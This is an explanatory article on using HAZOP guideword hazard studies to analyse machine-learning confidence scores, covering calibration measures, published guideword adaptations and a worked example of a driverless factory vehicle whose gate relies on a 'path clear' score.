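# Guideword Hazard Analysis of a Machine-Learning Confidence Score

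## Guideword hazard studies and confidence scores

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review in which a team looks for ways a design could depart from what its designers intended. The team takes one part of the design at a time, picks a relevant quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines it with each of a fixed list of short prompts called guidewords, such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse". Each combination suggests a departure, and the team works out what could cause it and what harm could follow. Chemical engineers devised the method for process plants, and others have since applied it to control software, train protection systems and robots.

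A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model gives with an answer, meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Many systems use the score in a gate, a rule that accepts an answer when its score reaches a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person, a second system or a cautious default action. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network has low confidence about whether the road is clear, and an automated diagnosis system should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. In both examples, a later step depends on the score, much as a distillation column depends on the flow into it, and a HAZOP lists the ways that dependence can go wrong.

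### How a HAZOP works

The guideword method, known as HAZOP, came out of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, in the 1960s. Plants were growing fast and some of the new ones ran badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity, and a vinyl acetate plant whose owners abandoned it within six months of start-up. Ken Gee, an ICI production manager, applied critical examination, which the company used to question management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. The review ran three days a week for four months and exposed many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen, according to *Trevor Kletz* (Flavell-While, 2012), a profile of the ICI safety adviser who promoted HAZOP and is sometimes credited with inventing it. Crawley dates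 the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. The Chemical Industries Association published the first guide to the method in 1977.

The international standard for HAZOP studies is IEC 61882, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2001. The current edition is the second, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), and the committee responsible for it has undertaken to leave the text unchanged until 2028. The standard divides a system into parts, which plant engineers usually call nodes. Each part is small enough for the team to state its design intent, which is the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. The quantities the team examines at a node are its parameters (the preferred term in the 2016 edition is "properties"). A deviation is a departure from the design intent.

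The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous plants in the Australian state, set out the order of work. The designer explains what the node is for and how it should behave. The discussion leader then combines a parameter with a guideword to name a deviation. For example, "flow" and "more" give high flow. The team asks what could cause the deviation, what hazards or operating difficulties would follow, and whether the operator would know it had happened. The team then considers the safeguards already in the design. If the causes are credible, the consequences matter and the safeguards are inadequate, the team records an action and names the person responsible for it. The meeting is meant to identify problems, which can be solved later.

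The guidelines include a worked example, an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from used cleaning solvent. A valve on the feed line holds the flow at a preset rate. Set out in full, the first entry in the team's worksheet comes to this:

| Node | Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed line to the distillation column | Flow | More | High flow | Fault in the flow controller | Liquid level rises and temperature falls; the column's heater reaches its limit, a line floods and the column stops operating | None | Fit an independent high-flow alarm (instrument engineer) |

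The alarm's independence matters because an alarm that took its reading from the faulty controller could fail along with it. The next entry on the same sheet is low flow, caused by a failed pump or a jammed valve. The team found no problem there, because the heater can handle it and the temperature controller adjusts the gas supply. Only one of the two opposite deviations in flow therefore calls for action, and a team that had asked only whether the flow might be "wrong" could easily have missed the difference.

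*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists the classical guidewords, adapted from the 2001 edition of the standard. Seven are general, and the last four concern clock time and sequence. The meanings below follow that list, and the examples are simple illustrations from a chemical plant.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intention is achieved and nothing else happens | No forward flow |
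| More | Quantitative increase | Flow too high |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Flow too low |
| As well as | The whole intention is achieved, with additions | The liquid carries an impurity |
| Part of | Only some of the intention is achieved | One ingredient of a mixture is absent |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intention | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Complete substitution: something quite different happens | The wrong liquid arrives |
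| Early | Sooner than expected by the clock | A valve opens at 08:50 instead of 09:00 |
| Late | Later than expected by the clock | The valve opens at 09:10 |
| Before | Too soon in the order of steps | Heating starts before filling |
| After | Too late in the order of steps | The coolant starts after the reaction |

Teams can add other guidewords to these, and some guidewords mean nothing for a given parameter. Crawley complains of studies that applied every guideword to every parameter anyway. But Guiochet points out that there is no systematic method for adapting the words to a new field, so the adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever makes it. The same is true of existing lists for machine learning.

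The IEC standard gives no reason to exclude a confidence score from a HAZOP. IEC counts individual signals in a control system among the parts that a team may study, and its definition of material includes data and software. One reason to choose a HAZOP over failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a common alternative, is where the analysis starts. An FMEA team supposes that a component has failed and traces the effects, whereas a HAZOP team starts from a quantity with an unwanted value and looks for causes. When a classifier attaches a score of 0.97 to a wrong answer, every line of code may have run as written, leaving no failed component to find.

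### Where the score comes from

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network the last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and a larger logit favours its class more strongly. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into shares of one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the share of class k is

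$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier answers with the class that has the largest share, and that share is usually its confidence score.

A network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. The network's answer is "cat", with a confidence of 0.665.

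Softmax turns any logits, even those of a network with random weights, into positive numbers that add up to one, which is why these three numbers look like probabilities. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in cat by 20 percentage points, to 0.867, without changing the order of the classes, and nothing in the formula determines which scale is correct. Softmax also has no option for "none of these", so given a photograph of a chair, it still divides the full total of one among cat, dog and fox.

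Training provides a better argument for reading the score as a probability. Developers commonly train classifiers to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the share given to the true class. The expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the model's outputs match the true probabilities, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. But training sets are finite, and once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident. If the photograph above does show a cat, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues connect this mechanism with the overconfidence they measured in the networks of 2017. Whether a particular model's scores behave as probabilities therefore has to be measured, and the same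 goes for scores produced in other ways, such as a percentage that a language model writes beside its answer.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of right answers. If a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

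The definition applies to groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show that a score of 0.8 was mistaken.

Scores vary continuously, so a test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same score. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into M bins by score and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

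$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have a score of 0.9, and three of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. The other five have a score of 0.6, and three of those are also right, so the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

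This figure is an average, so it can hide larger gaps that matter in a hazard study. A gate with its threshold at 0.8 would accept only the first five answers, where the gap is 0.3, twice the reported average. For high-risk uses in which the worst case counts, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. The formula also takes the absolute value of each gap, which discards its direction. A bin with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6 contributes as much as one with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9, although the scores are too high in the first and too low in the second. A HAZOP team would treat these as separate deviations, "more" and "less", and their consequences may have little in common.

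Ranking, a different property, is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers a gate would accept against the share of wrong answers it would accept as the threshold falls. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel applied this measure to softmax scores in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They split a classifier's test-set answers into right and wrong, scored each answer by its top softmax share, and computed the area.

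The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong answer, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the score separates them no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

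Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, and the reverse inference fails as well. Consider ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two invented ways of scoring them, with ECE computed over ten equal bins:

| Scoring method | Score of the seven right answers | Score of the three wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

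The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since seven answers in ten are right, but it is useless to a gate because any threshold up to 0.70 accepts all ten answers and any higher threshold refers all ten. The inflated score is badly calibrated, because the answers at 0.85 are all wrong, yet a threshold of 0.90 accepts every right answer and refers every wrong one. An engineer who wanted answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, took the inflated scores at face value and set the threshold at 0.80 would accept all three wrong answers.

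Rescaling the scores without changing their order can change their calibration but not the AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order and calibration depends on the values. A test report that gives only AUROC or only a calibration measure leaves some deviations unexamined.

Both figures also describe only the data used to compute them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops during operation. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, so a low calibration error measured under that assumption is no evidence about a system whose inputs have since changed.

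## Stating what the score is for and choosing the guidewords

A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent, so someone has to write down that intent before the team applies the guidewords. This is easy for a feed line, because the designer can specify a flow rate and a meter can show whether the line delivers it. No meter can check a single confidence score of 0.99, so the team has to state what the score means and who relies on it. The meaning of each guideword depends on that statement.

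### An example: the factory vehicle

In this hypothetical example, a small driverless vehicle carries parts between machines in a factory. A vision model checks the path ahead and, when it detects nothing in the way, issues a "path clear" verdict with a confidence score. It issues 10,000 of these verdicts a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score takes only three values. The gate accepts any verdict with a score of at least 0.95.

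| Score | Verdicts a day | Wrong verdicts | Share wrong | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% | Accepts |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | Refers |
| 0.60 | 500 | 200 | 40% | Refers |
| All | 10,000 | 430 | 4.3% | |

A verdict is wrong when something is in the path after all. If the gate accepts the verdict, the vehicle drives on. The other 2,000 verdicts go to a remote operator, who looks at the camera picture and decides. The operator can answer 3,000 referrals a day, so could take 1,000 more. The example also assumes that the operator catches every error. No real operator does, but this way any change in the number of accepted errors comes from the score and the gate.

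On an ordinary day, the gate accepts 80 errors and refers 350. A detection mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it catches. The faults here are wrong answers, and the gate refers 350 out of 430, so its coverage is 81%. The other 1,650 referrals concern paths that were clear.

These scores are perfectly calibrated, since the share of correct verdicts in each group equals the score. The AUROC is about 0.85. The vehicle still accepts 80 errors a day, even though the score works exactly as its designers intended. Raising the threshold above 0.99 would not solve this, because it would send all 10,000 verdicts to an operator who can answer only 3,000. A threshold of 0.90 would cut the referrals to 500 but raise the accepted errors to 230.

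An accepted error does not always cause a collision. The person in the path may have moved away by the time the vehicle arrives, or a separate laser scanner may stop the vehicle. The figure of 80 is the number of times that only luck or another safeguard can prevent a collision.

### Writing the design intent

IEC suggests that a team can describe a part of a system by the input it takes from a source, the activity it performs on that input, and the output it sends to a destination. For a confidence score, the corresponding statement has to cover the event whose probability the score gives, the inputs for which it holds, the time by which it must arrive, and its user. A statement for the factory vehicle might read:

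> For each "path clear" verdict, the score is the probability that no person or object is in the stretch of path the vehicle is about to enter. It is valid for images the vehicle's own cameras take in areas and lighting where engineers have checked the score's calibration. It reaches the gate while the vehicle can still stop before that stretch. The gate uses it to choose between driving on and asking the remote operator.

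The event is the part designers most easily leave vague. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, give the example of a model that is 93% certain that an object is a pedestrian. That figure applies to the label, not to whether the pedestrian is where the model places them or whether a second pedestrian is standing behind the first. Molloy and McDermid add that such measures often lack a sound statistical basis.

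A confidence score can be accurate and still be dangerous if it gives the probability of the wrong event. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe a lane-keeping system on a road where workers have removed the old lane markings. The model may still detect traces of the old lines and accurately estimate the distance to them, and the car then leaves its lane. Suppose the model gave those detections a score of 0.99. A team will find little wrong with that score if the design intent defines it as "the probability that the detected line is a lane marking". The team can see the deviation, a score that is far too high, only if the definition is "the probability that the detected line bounds the current lane".

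For the inputs, Molloy and McDermid's three sources of uncertainty are a useful check. Model fit is the uncertainty inherent in the model even under good conditions. Data quality covers poor conditions such as bad light or a degraded sensor. Scope compliance concerns the possibility that someone is using the model outside its intended setting. Engineers can cover dim light and dirty lenses by including them in the data they use to check calibration, but they cannot do this for whatever lies outside the scope. If the design intent names the scope, the team can at least ask how the vehicle would detect that it had left it.

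Timing matters because a right answer with a well-founded score may still come too late. Molloy and McDermid cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The intent therefore includes a deadline for each score. It also includes a date after which the site should no longer assume that the calibration check holds.

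The user determines which errors in the score have any effect. A gate with its threshold at 0.95 treats 0.96 and 0.99 alike, so an error that moves a score from one to the other changes nothing that the vehicle does. Other users are less forgiving:

- **Sensor fusion** combines the evidence from several sensors, and it uses the number itself. Suppose that clear and blocked paths are equally likely beforehand and that two sensors with independent errors each report "clear" with a score of 0.90. Each report gives odds of 9 to 1. Multiplied together, they give 81 to 1, or a 1.2% chance that the path is blocked. If each sensor is in fact right only 80% of the time, the true odds are 4 to 1 for each and 16 to 1 together, and the chance of a blocked path is 5.9%. Doubling the error rate of each sensor has raised the combined rate almost fivefold.
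- **A planner** may weigh the risk of a collision against the cost of stopping. If it treats a collision as 50 times as bad as a stop, it should proceed only when the chance of an obstacle is below one in 50, which means a score above 0.98. With a heavier load or a higher speed the ratio changes and the threshold moves, so the score has to be accurate over a wide range.
- **A person** reads the score and decides how far to trust the answer. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial settings, warns of both directions of error here. High confidence in wrong advice can feed automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, while a reader may ignore correct advice that comes with low confidence.

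If a gate and a display use the same score, the team should examine each use separately. The deviation may be the same in both worksheets, but the consequences and safeguards will differ.

### What one verdict can show

Suppose the vehicle issues a "path clear" verdict with a score of 0.99 and there is a pallet in the way. This error alone doesn't show that the model was overconfident, because under the design intent one verdict in 100 at that score should be wrong, or 80 a day in the example.

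Calibration applies to groups of answers, so "too high" and "too low" describe a group of verdicts rather than a single one, with few exceptions. One exception is a wrong verdict with a score of exactly 1, which shows that the score was too high. Another is a score of 1.3, which is invalid whatever the verdict.

The group also has to be large enough. If the verdicts at 0.99 are independent and the score is accurate, 8,000 verdicts a day will produce an average of 80 errors, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the count will fall between 62 and 98 on most days. A day with 160 errors would be strong evidence that the scores were too high. In a sample of only 100 verdicts, an accurate score of 0.99 would still produce three or more errors about 8% of the time, so three errors would be weak evidence. Real verdicts are rarely independent. A vehicle approaching one badly lit pallet may issue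 a dozen wrong verdicts about it in a few seconds, and an engineer who counts them as a dozen separate failures will overstate the evidence.

A score can be accurate overall but too high for one group. The 8,000 verdicts at 0.99 might include 500 from a loading bay, with 40 of the 80 errors among them. The error rate would then be 8% in the bay and about 0.5% elsewhere, while the overall rate for the day would still be exactly 1%. A worksheet entry that reads "score too high" is therefore incomplete. It should name the group ("accepted verdicts in the loading bay") and the gap that counts as a deviation, which has to be wider than chance alone would produce.

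Ranking is also a property of groups of verdicts. With an AUROC of 0.85, some correct verdicts will score lower than some incorrect ones even when everything works as intended, so one such pair does not indicate a fault.

Absence and delay can be detected without knowing whether the path was really clear. If the gate receives no score for the verdict at 10:42, the log of that one verdict records the fault. If the score arrives after the vehicle has entered the stretch, two timestamps show it.

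This difference affects which safeguards a team can credit. Software can detect a missing or delayed score immediately. To detect a score that is too high, someone has to check afterwards which verdicts were right, and in the example the operator sees only the referred ones. The operator's reviews would show every day how often verdicts scored 0.90 and 0.60 were right, but would provide no information about the 8,000 verdicts scored 0.99, which are the ones the vehicle acts on.

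### Three published adaptations

Several groups have adapted the guidewords to machine learning, mostly for parameters other than confidence. Molloy and McDermid examined which of the eleven classical guidewords suit a system that detects objects with cameras. They kept nine and gave them new meanings. For example, "no" becomes a missed object and "other than" becomes a wrong classification. They dropped "before" and "after" because they were concerned with what the vehicle's picture of the world contains, not the order in which things entered it.

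They also added "intermittent", for an object that the system detects, loses and detects again. They accept that this could count as a special case of "no", but argue that a separate word makes the team consider it. The Tempe crash supports their argument, because Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg in the seconds before the impact and discarded the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, although she was crossing the road.

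Their worksheets for camera-based lane centring cover six parameters, such as lane markings and the curvature of the lane ahead, but not confidence. The curvature entries are still a good model for a score, because curvature is also a number that can be wrong in either direction. If the system overestimates the curvature, the car slows down more than it needs to and traffic builds up behind it. If it underestimates the curvature, the car enters the curve too fast and may leave the road.

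SHARD, a 1990s version of HAZOP designed for software, has a shorter list of guidewords. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies SHARD to a robot for breast screening, lists them as omission, commission, early, late and value. Molloy and McDermid passed over SHARD because it implicitly assumes simple data, such as single numbers, and camera images are much richer. A confidence score is a single number, so by their reasoning SHARD should suit it. However, the guideword "value" covers both scores that are too high and scores that are too low, and the curvature entries show how different those two cases can be.

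Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper, took a different route. Their method, HILLS, divides the study into three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with a camera. At the development level they gave "more" and "less" a new meaning, the amount of data, and made "part of" mean an incomplete definition or setting. They also introduced five new words:

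| New guideword | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A wrong setting or data value |
| Invalid | An invalid value or flow of data, which may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | An incomplete data value |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data |

Most of these words lead to causes in development. In the printed worksheets, for example, "wrong" leads to mislabelled images and badly chosen training settings. That is useful when a team already has a deviation and wants to know where it came from, but less useful for finding out what a score might do in operation. The worksheets use a measure of confidence as a safeguard, since one listed mitigation is for the vehicle to keep the maximum safe distance if it is uncertain. A HAZOP of the score would examine whether the vehicle can tell when it is uncertain, and none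 of the printed entries addresses that question. The paper also calls the choice of guidewords quite subjective and notes that experts may use different words for the same cause.

Confidence does appear as a parameter in a conference presentation from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposed adding new guidewords, among them "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and applied them to a self-driving flatbed vehicle in a factory. The entry for confidence comes to this:

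| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Path planning |
| Parameter | Model confidence |
| Guideword | Overconfidence |
| Deviation | The vehicle is too confident that it will clear obstacles and attempts risky manoeuvres |
| Causes | Poor validation of the confidence scores; no measurement of uncertainty |
| Consequences | Collision with people or equipment; damaged goods; the system locks out |
| Safeguards | Human supervision; limits on where the vehicle may go |
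| Recommendations | Use explainable AI for the confidence scores; build uncertainty estimates into path planning |

The entry treats the score as something that can go wrong by itself, and lists poor validation as a cause. Its recommendations are weaker. Explainable AI methods show which features of an input led to an output, but not whether 99% of verdicts with a score of 0.99 are right. Checking that requires comparing scores with outcomes. The entry also doesn't specify which verdicts it concerns or how large a gap between scores and outcomes counts as overconfidence.

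The same worksheet has a separate entry for "drift" under the parameter "algorithm state", where it means that the vehicle's performance degrades over time. Chambers does not apply it to confidence. Elsewhere, the presentation assigns failure probabilities to the vehicle's layers of protection, which affect how often an accepted error becomes a collision. This is research, and the slides state that they do not necessarily reflect HSE policy. HSE's tasks for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI.

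### New words or old ones

"Overconfidence" is a deviation rather than a guideword, because it already includes the parameter. Combining the guideword "more" with the parameter "confidence" gives overconfidence, and the next guideword, "less", gives underconfidence without anyone having to think of it in advance. Starting with "overconfidence" would not lead a team to underconfidence. Chambers's worksheet has no entry for underconfidence, but he labels the worksheet an excerpt, so the omission does not prove that he overlooked it.

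"Drift" has the same limitation. It suggests gradual change, so a team using it may not ask what happens when the factory replaces all its lamps overnight. "Wrong", from HILLS, has the opposite weakness because it covers both directions of error without separating them, as "wrong flow" would have in the refinery example.

Published guideword lists for self-driving cars have kept pairs of opposites. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, describes two such lists. Bagschik and colleagues (2016) used "too large" and "too small" for both perception and action. Becker and colleagues (2018) used seven phrases to examine a lane-centring system for the US road safety agency. Two of them form a pair, "more than intended" and "less than intended". The other five cover a function that fails altogether, cuts in and out, acts in the wrong direction, acts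 without being called for, or locks. The analysts applied all seven to each of 24 functions, 168 combinations in all, and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. Several of these phrases fit a confidence score with little change. For example, "locked function" could describe a score stuck at one value.

New guidewords can still be useful. An engineer hearing "more confidence" for the first time may take it for an improvement and miss the hazard. Hawkins remarks that the success of a HAZOP depends on how the team interprets the guidewords, and that there is little guidance on interpreting them for autonomous driving. As with "intermittent", a strictly redundant word can also prompt the team to consider a case they would otherwise skip. Authors continue to coin new sets. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a 90-minute exercise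 in which a decision-maker looks for unrecorded objections using "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if".

Every extra guideword adds meeting time, and Guiochet warns that a list can be too long, as well as too short, for the analysis to be relevant. The practical solution is to keep the classical word in the guideword column and put the modern term in the deviation column. "More" then leads to "overconfidence", and the team can still use "less" to consider underconfidence.

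### Five guidewords for a confidence score

Five classical guidewords cover the main ways a score can depart from its design intent. Of the five entries below, only "more" has a direct precedent in the worksheets of the three adaptations. The other four borrow a word or an idea that was applied to something else. Their interpretations for a confidence score are new, so a team should treat them as proposals to test against its own system.

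| Guideword | Deviation of the confidence score | Evidence needed | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | The scores of a group of answers are higher than the share that is right | A group of answers with known outcomes | The "overconfidence" entry by Chambers |
| Less | The scores of a group of answers are lower than the share that is right | A group of answers with known outcomes | No worksheet entry; *ADMITBench* describes the effect on a reader |
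| Reverse | Wrong answers tend to have higher scores than right ones | A group of answers with known outcomes | Molloy and McDermid use the word for a change of sign |
| Late | The score fits earlier conditions and not the present ones | One timestamp for an old image; a group of answers for an old calibration | The "drift" entry by Chambers, for the state of the algorithm |
| No | The score is missing, frozen or intermittent | One answer for a missing score; a short run of answers for the others | "No" and "intermittent" in Molloy and McDermid, for detected objects |

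"More" and "less" mean that the score is higher or lower than the observed share of right answers, not than its usual level. If the factory clears its aisles and the average score rises from 0.96 to 0.98, that is not a deviation as long as the share of right answers has risen to match.

"Reverse" needs the most adaptation. Molloy and McDermid use it when a number has the wrong sign, so that a pedestrian walking away from the car appears to be approaching. A score between 0 and 1 has no sign to change, so the classical meaning, the logical opposite of the intention, works better. A higher score is intended to mean a better chance that the answer is right, so "reverse" applies when a higher score means a lower chance. For a whole set of answers, this corresponds to an AUROC below 0.5.

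"Late" traditionally refers to clock time, so it covers a score that misses its deadline. In the table, it also covers a score that arrives on time but is based on old information, such as an image from two seconds ago or a calibration check from before the factory changed its lighting. The gate receives a normal-looking number in both of these examples.

The guideword "no" covers a frozen score as well as a missing one, because a value that never changes carries no information about the current verdict. The gate still acts on a frozen score, accepting everything if it sticks at 0.99 and referring everything if it sticks at 0.60, so the team should analyze the two cases separately.

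That leaves six classical words: "as well as", "part of", "other than", "early", "before" and "after". The mammography study offers a good model for handling them, because its analysts noted where a guideword did not apply to a step. A line in the worksheet explaining why a word was left out takes a minute to write and shows later reviewers that the team considered it.

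## More: the score is too high

For a confidence score, the guideword "more" means that the scores for a group of answers are higher than the share of those answers that are correct. Machine-learning researchers call this overconfidence. It is easy to miss because a rising score looks like a sign that the model is improving.

### The factory vehicle with an inflated score

Suppose the factory vehicle's vision model starts to report 0.99 for all 1,500 verdicts that used to score 0.90. The model still makes the same mistakes.

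| | Ordinary day | 0.90 group reported as 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 80 | 230 |
| Share wrong among accepted verdicts | 1% | 2.4% |
| Referrals | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share wrong among referrals | 17.5% | 40% |
| Diagnostic coverage | 81% | 47% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0135 |

The vehicle now acts on nearly three times as many wrong verdicts, yet the figures a site manager sees every day have improved. The vehicle stops less often. The operator has a quarter as much work as before, and more of it is worthwhile, since 40% of referrals now concern a path that really is blocked. The operator's reviews still show that 60% of verdicts scored 0.60 are right, which matches the score. Diagnostic coverage has dropped sharply, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many errors the gate accepted.

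Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured a much worse case in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use. They also let the classifiers decline to answer when confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, the classifiers still answered almost everything, and their mean accuracy was 0.15. A gate relying on those scores would have accepted mostly wrong answers and referred almost none.

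An overly high score can make sensor fusion fail even when no threshold is applied. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, point out that a system can use uncertainty estimates to choose between contradictory inputs. Suppose the vehicle's camera reports "clear" at 0.99 while its laser scanner reports "blocked" at 0.95, with independent errors and even odds beforehand. The camera's odds are 99 to 1 for a clear path and the scanner's are 19 to 1 against. Together they give 99 to 19, or an 84% chance that the path is clear. If the camera's "clear" reports at 0.99 are actually right only 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 19 and the chance of a clear path is 32%.

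The inflated score lets the camera override a scanner that is probably right. A team that lists the scanner as a safeguard against camera errors should check that the scanner can stop the vehicle without going through the fusion step.

### A measure for the dangerous direction

An ECE of 0.0135 is well below the 0.04 to 0.10 that Guo and colleagues found for most of the networks they tested in 2017. But ECE is an average that ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. If 1,500 typical verdicts from the 0.99 group had scored 0.90 instead, the ECE would again be 0.0135, but the gate would accept fewer errors than usual.

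Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases. They were working on monitors that estimate, while a machine is running, whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold. An overestimate there could leave the machine running without a valid proof. Their conservative calibration error (CCE) is the largest amount by which the score overstates the chance of being right:

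$$\text{CCE} = \max_{p}\,\bigl[\,p - P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = p)\,\bigr]$$

The formula has no absolute value, so an understated score gives a negative gap, which cannot raise the maximum above zero. Ruchkin and colleagues call a monitor conservative when its CCE is zero or less, because "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". This is only partly true of the factory, where an operator has to answer every false alarm, but a missed alarm is the error that can cause a collision.

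| | ECE | CCE | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,500 verdicts move from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 | 230 |
| 1,500 verdicts move from 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.0135 | 0 | 65 |

CCE gets the direction right, but it has weaknesses as an acceptance test for a gate. A value of 0.0142 still looks harmless. CCE also takes the worst gap at any score, including scores so low that the gate refers the answer anyway. It is sensitive to small samples too. If only ten test verdicts score 0.99 and one of them is wrong, the gap is 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

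The number looks harmless because it is on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.99 allows for an error rate of only 0.01. A team can reveal the problem by comparing the number of errors predicted by the scores of accepted verdicts with the number that occurred. In the example, the gate accepted 9,500 verdicts at 0.99. Those scores predict 95 errors, but there were 230, or 2.4 times as many. On an ordinary day the ratio is 1. This ratio is not a standard measure, but it shows whether scores are too high or too low, covers only the answers the vehicle acts on, and is in units a safety engineer can use.

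### Why scores run high

Most classifiers learn from all-or-nothing labels. The label on a photograph of a cat gives "cat" a share of 1 and every other class 0, even if the photograph is so blurred that a third of people would call it a dog. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that such labels push networks towards overconfidence, because training penalises any share below 1 for the labelled class.

The labels alone don't make the score too high, though. If the training set held thousands of near-identical blurred photographs, two thirds labelled "cat" and one third "dog", the loss would be lowest at a share of about 0.67 for "cat", which is the correct probability. But each photograph usually appears in training with only one label, and a large network can fit that label almost perfectly.

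Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for those images became less accurate, as measured by negative log-likelihood. Calibration error was also larger in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They did not claim that these factors cause overconfidence.

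An experiment that changed the labels gives stronger evidence. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained some of their 420 classifiers with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's share to the other classes. With 5% smoothing and three classes, the target for "cat" drops from 1 to 0.967. They also combined smoothing with an adjustment that rewards less concentrated outputs. Among classifiers trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest calibration error under distribution shift on seven of eight tasks, before any later correction. Neither adjustment alone was as consistent.

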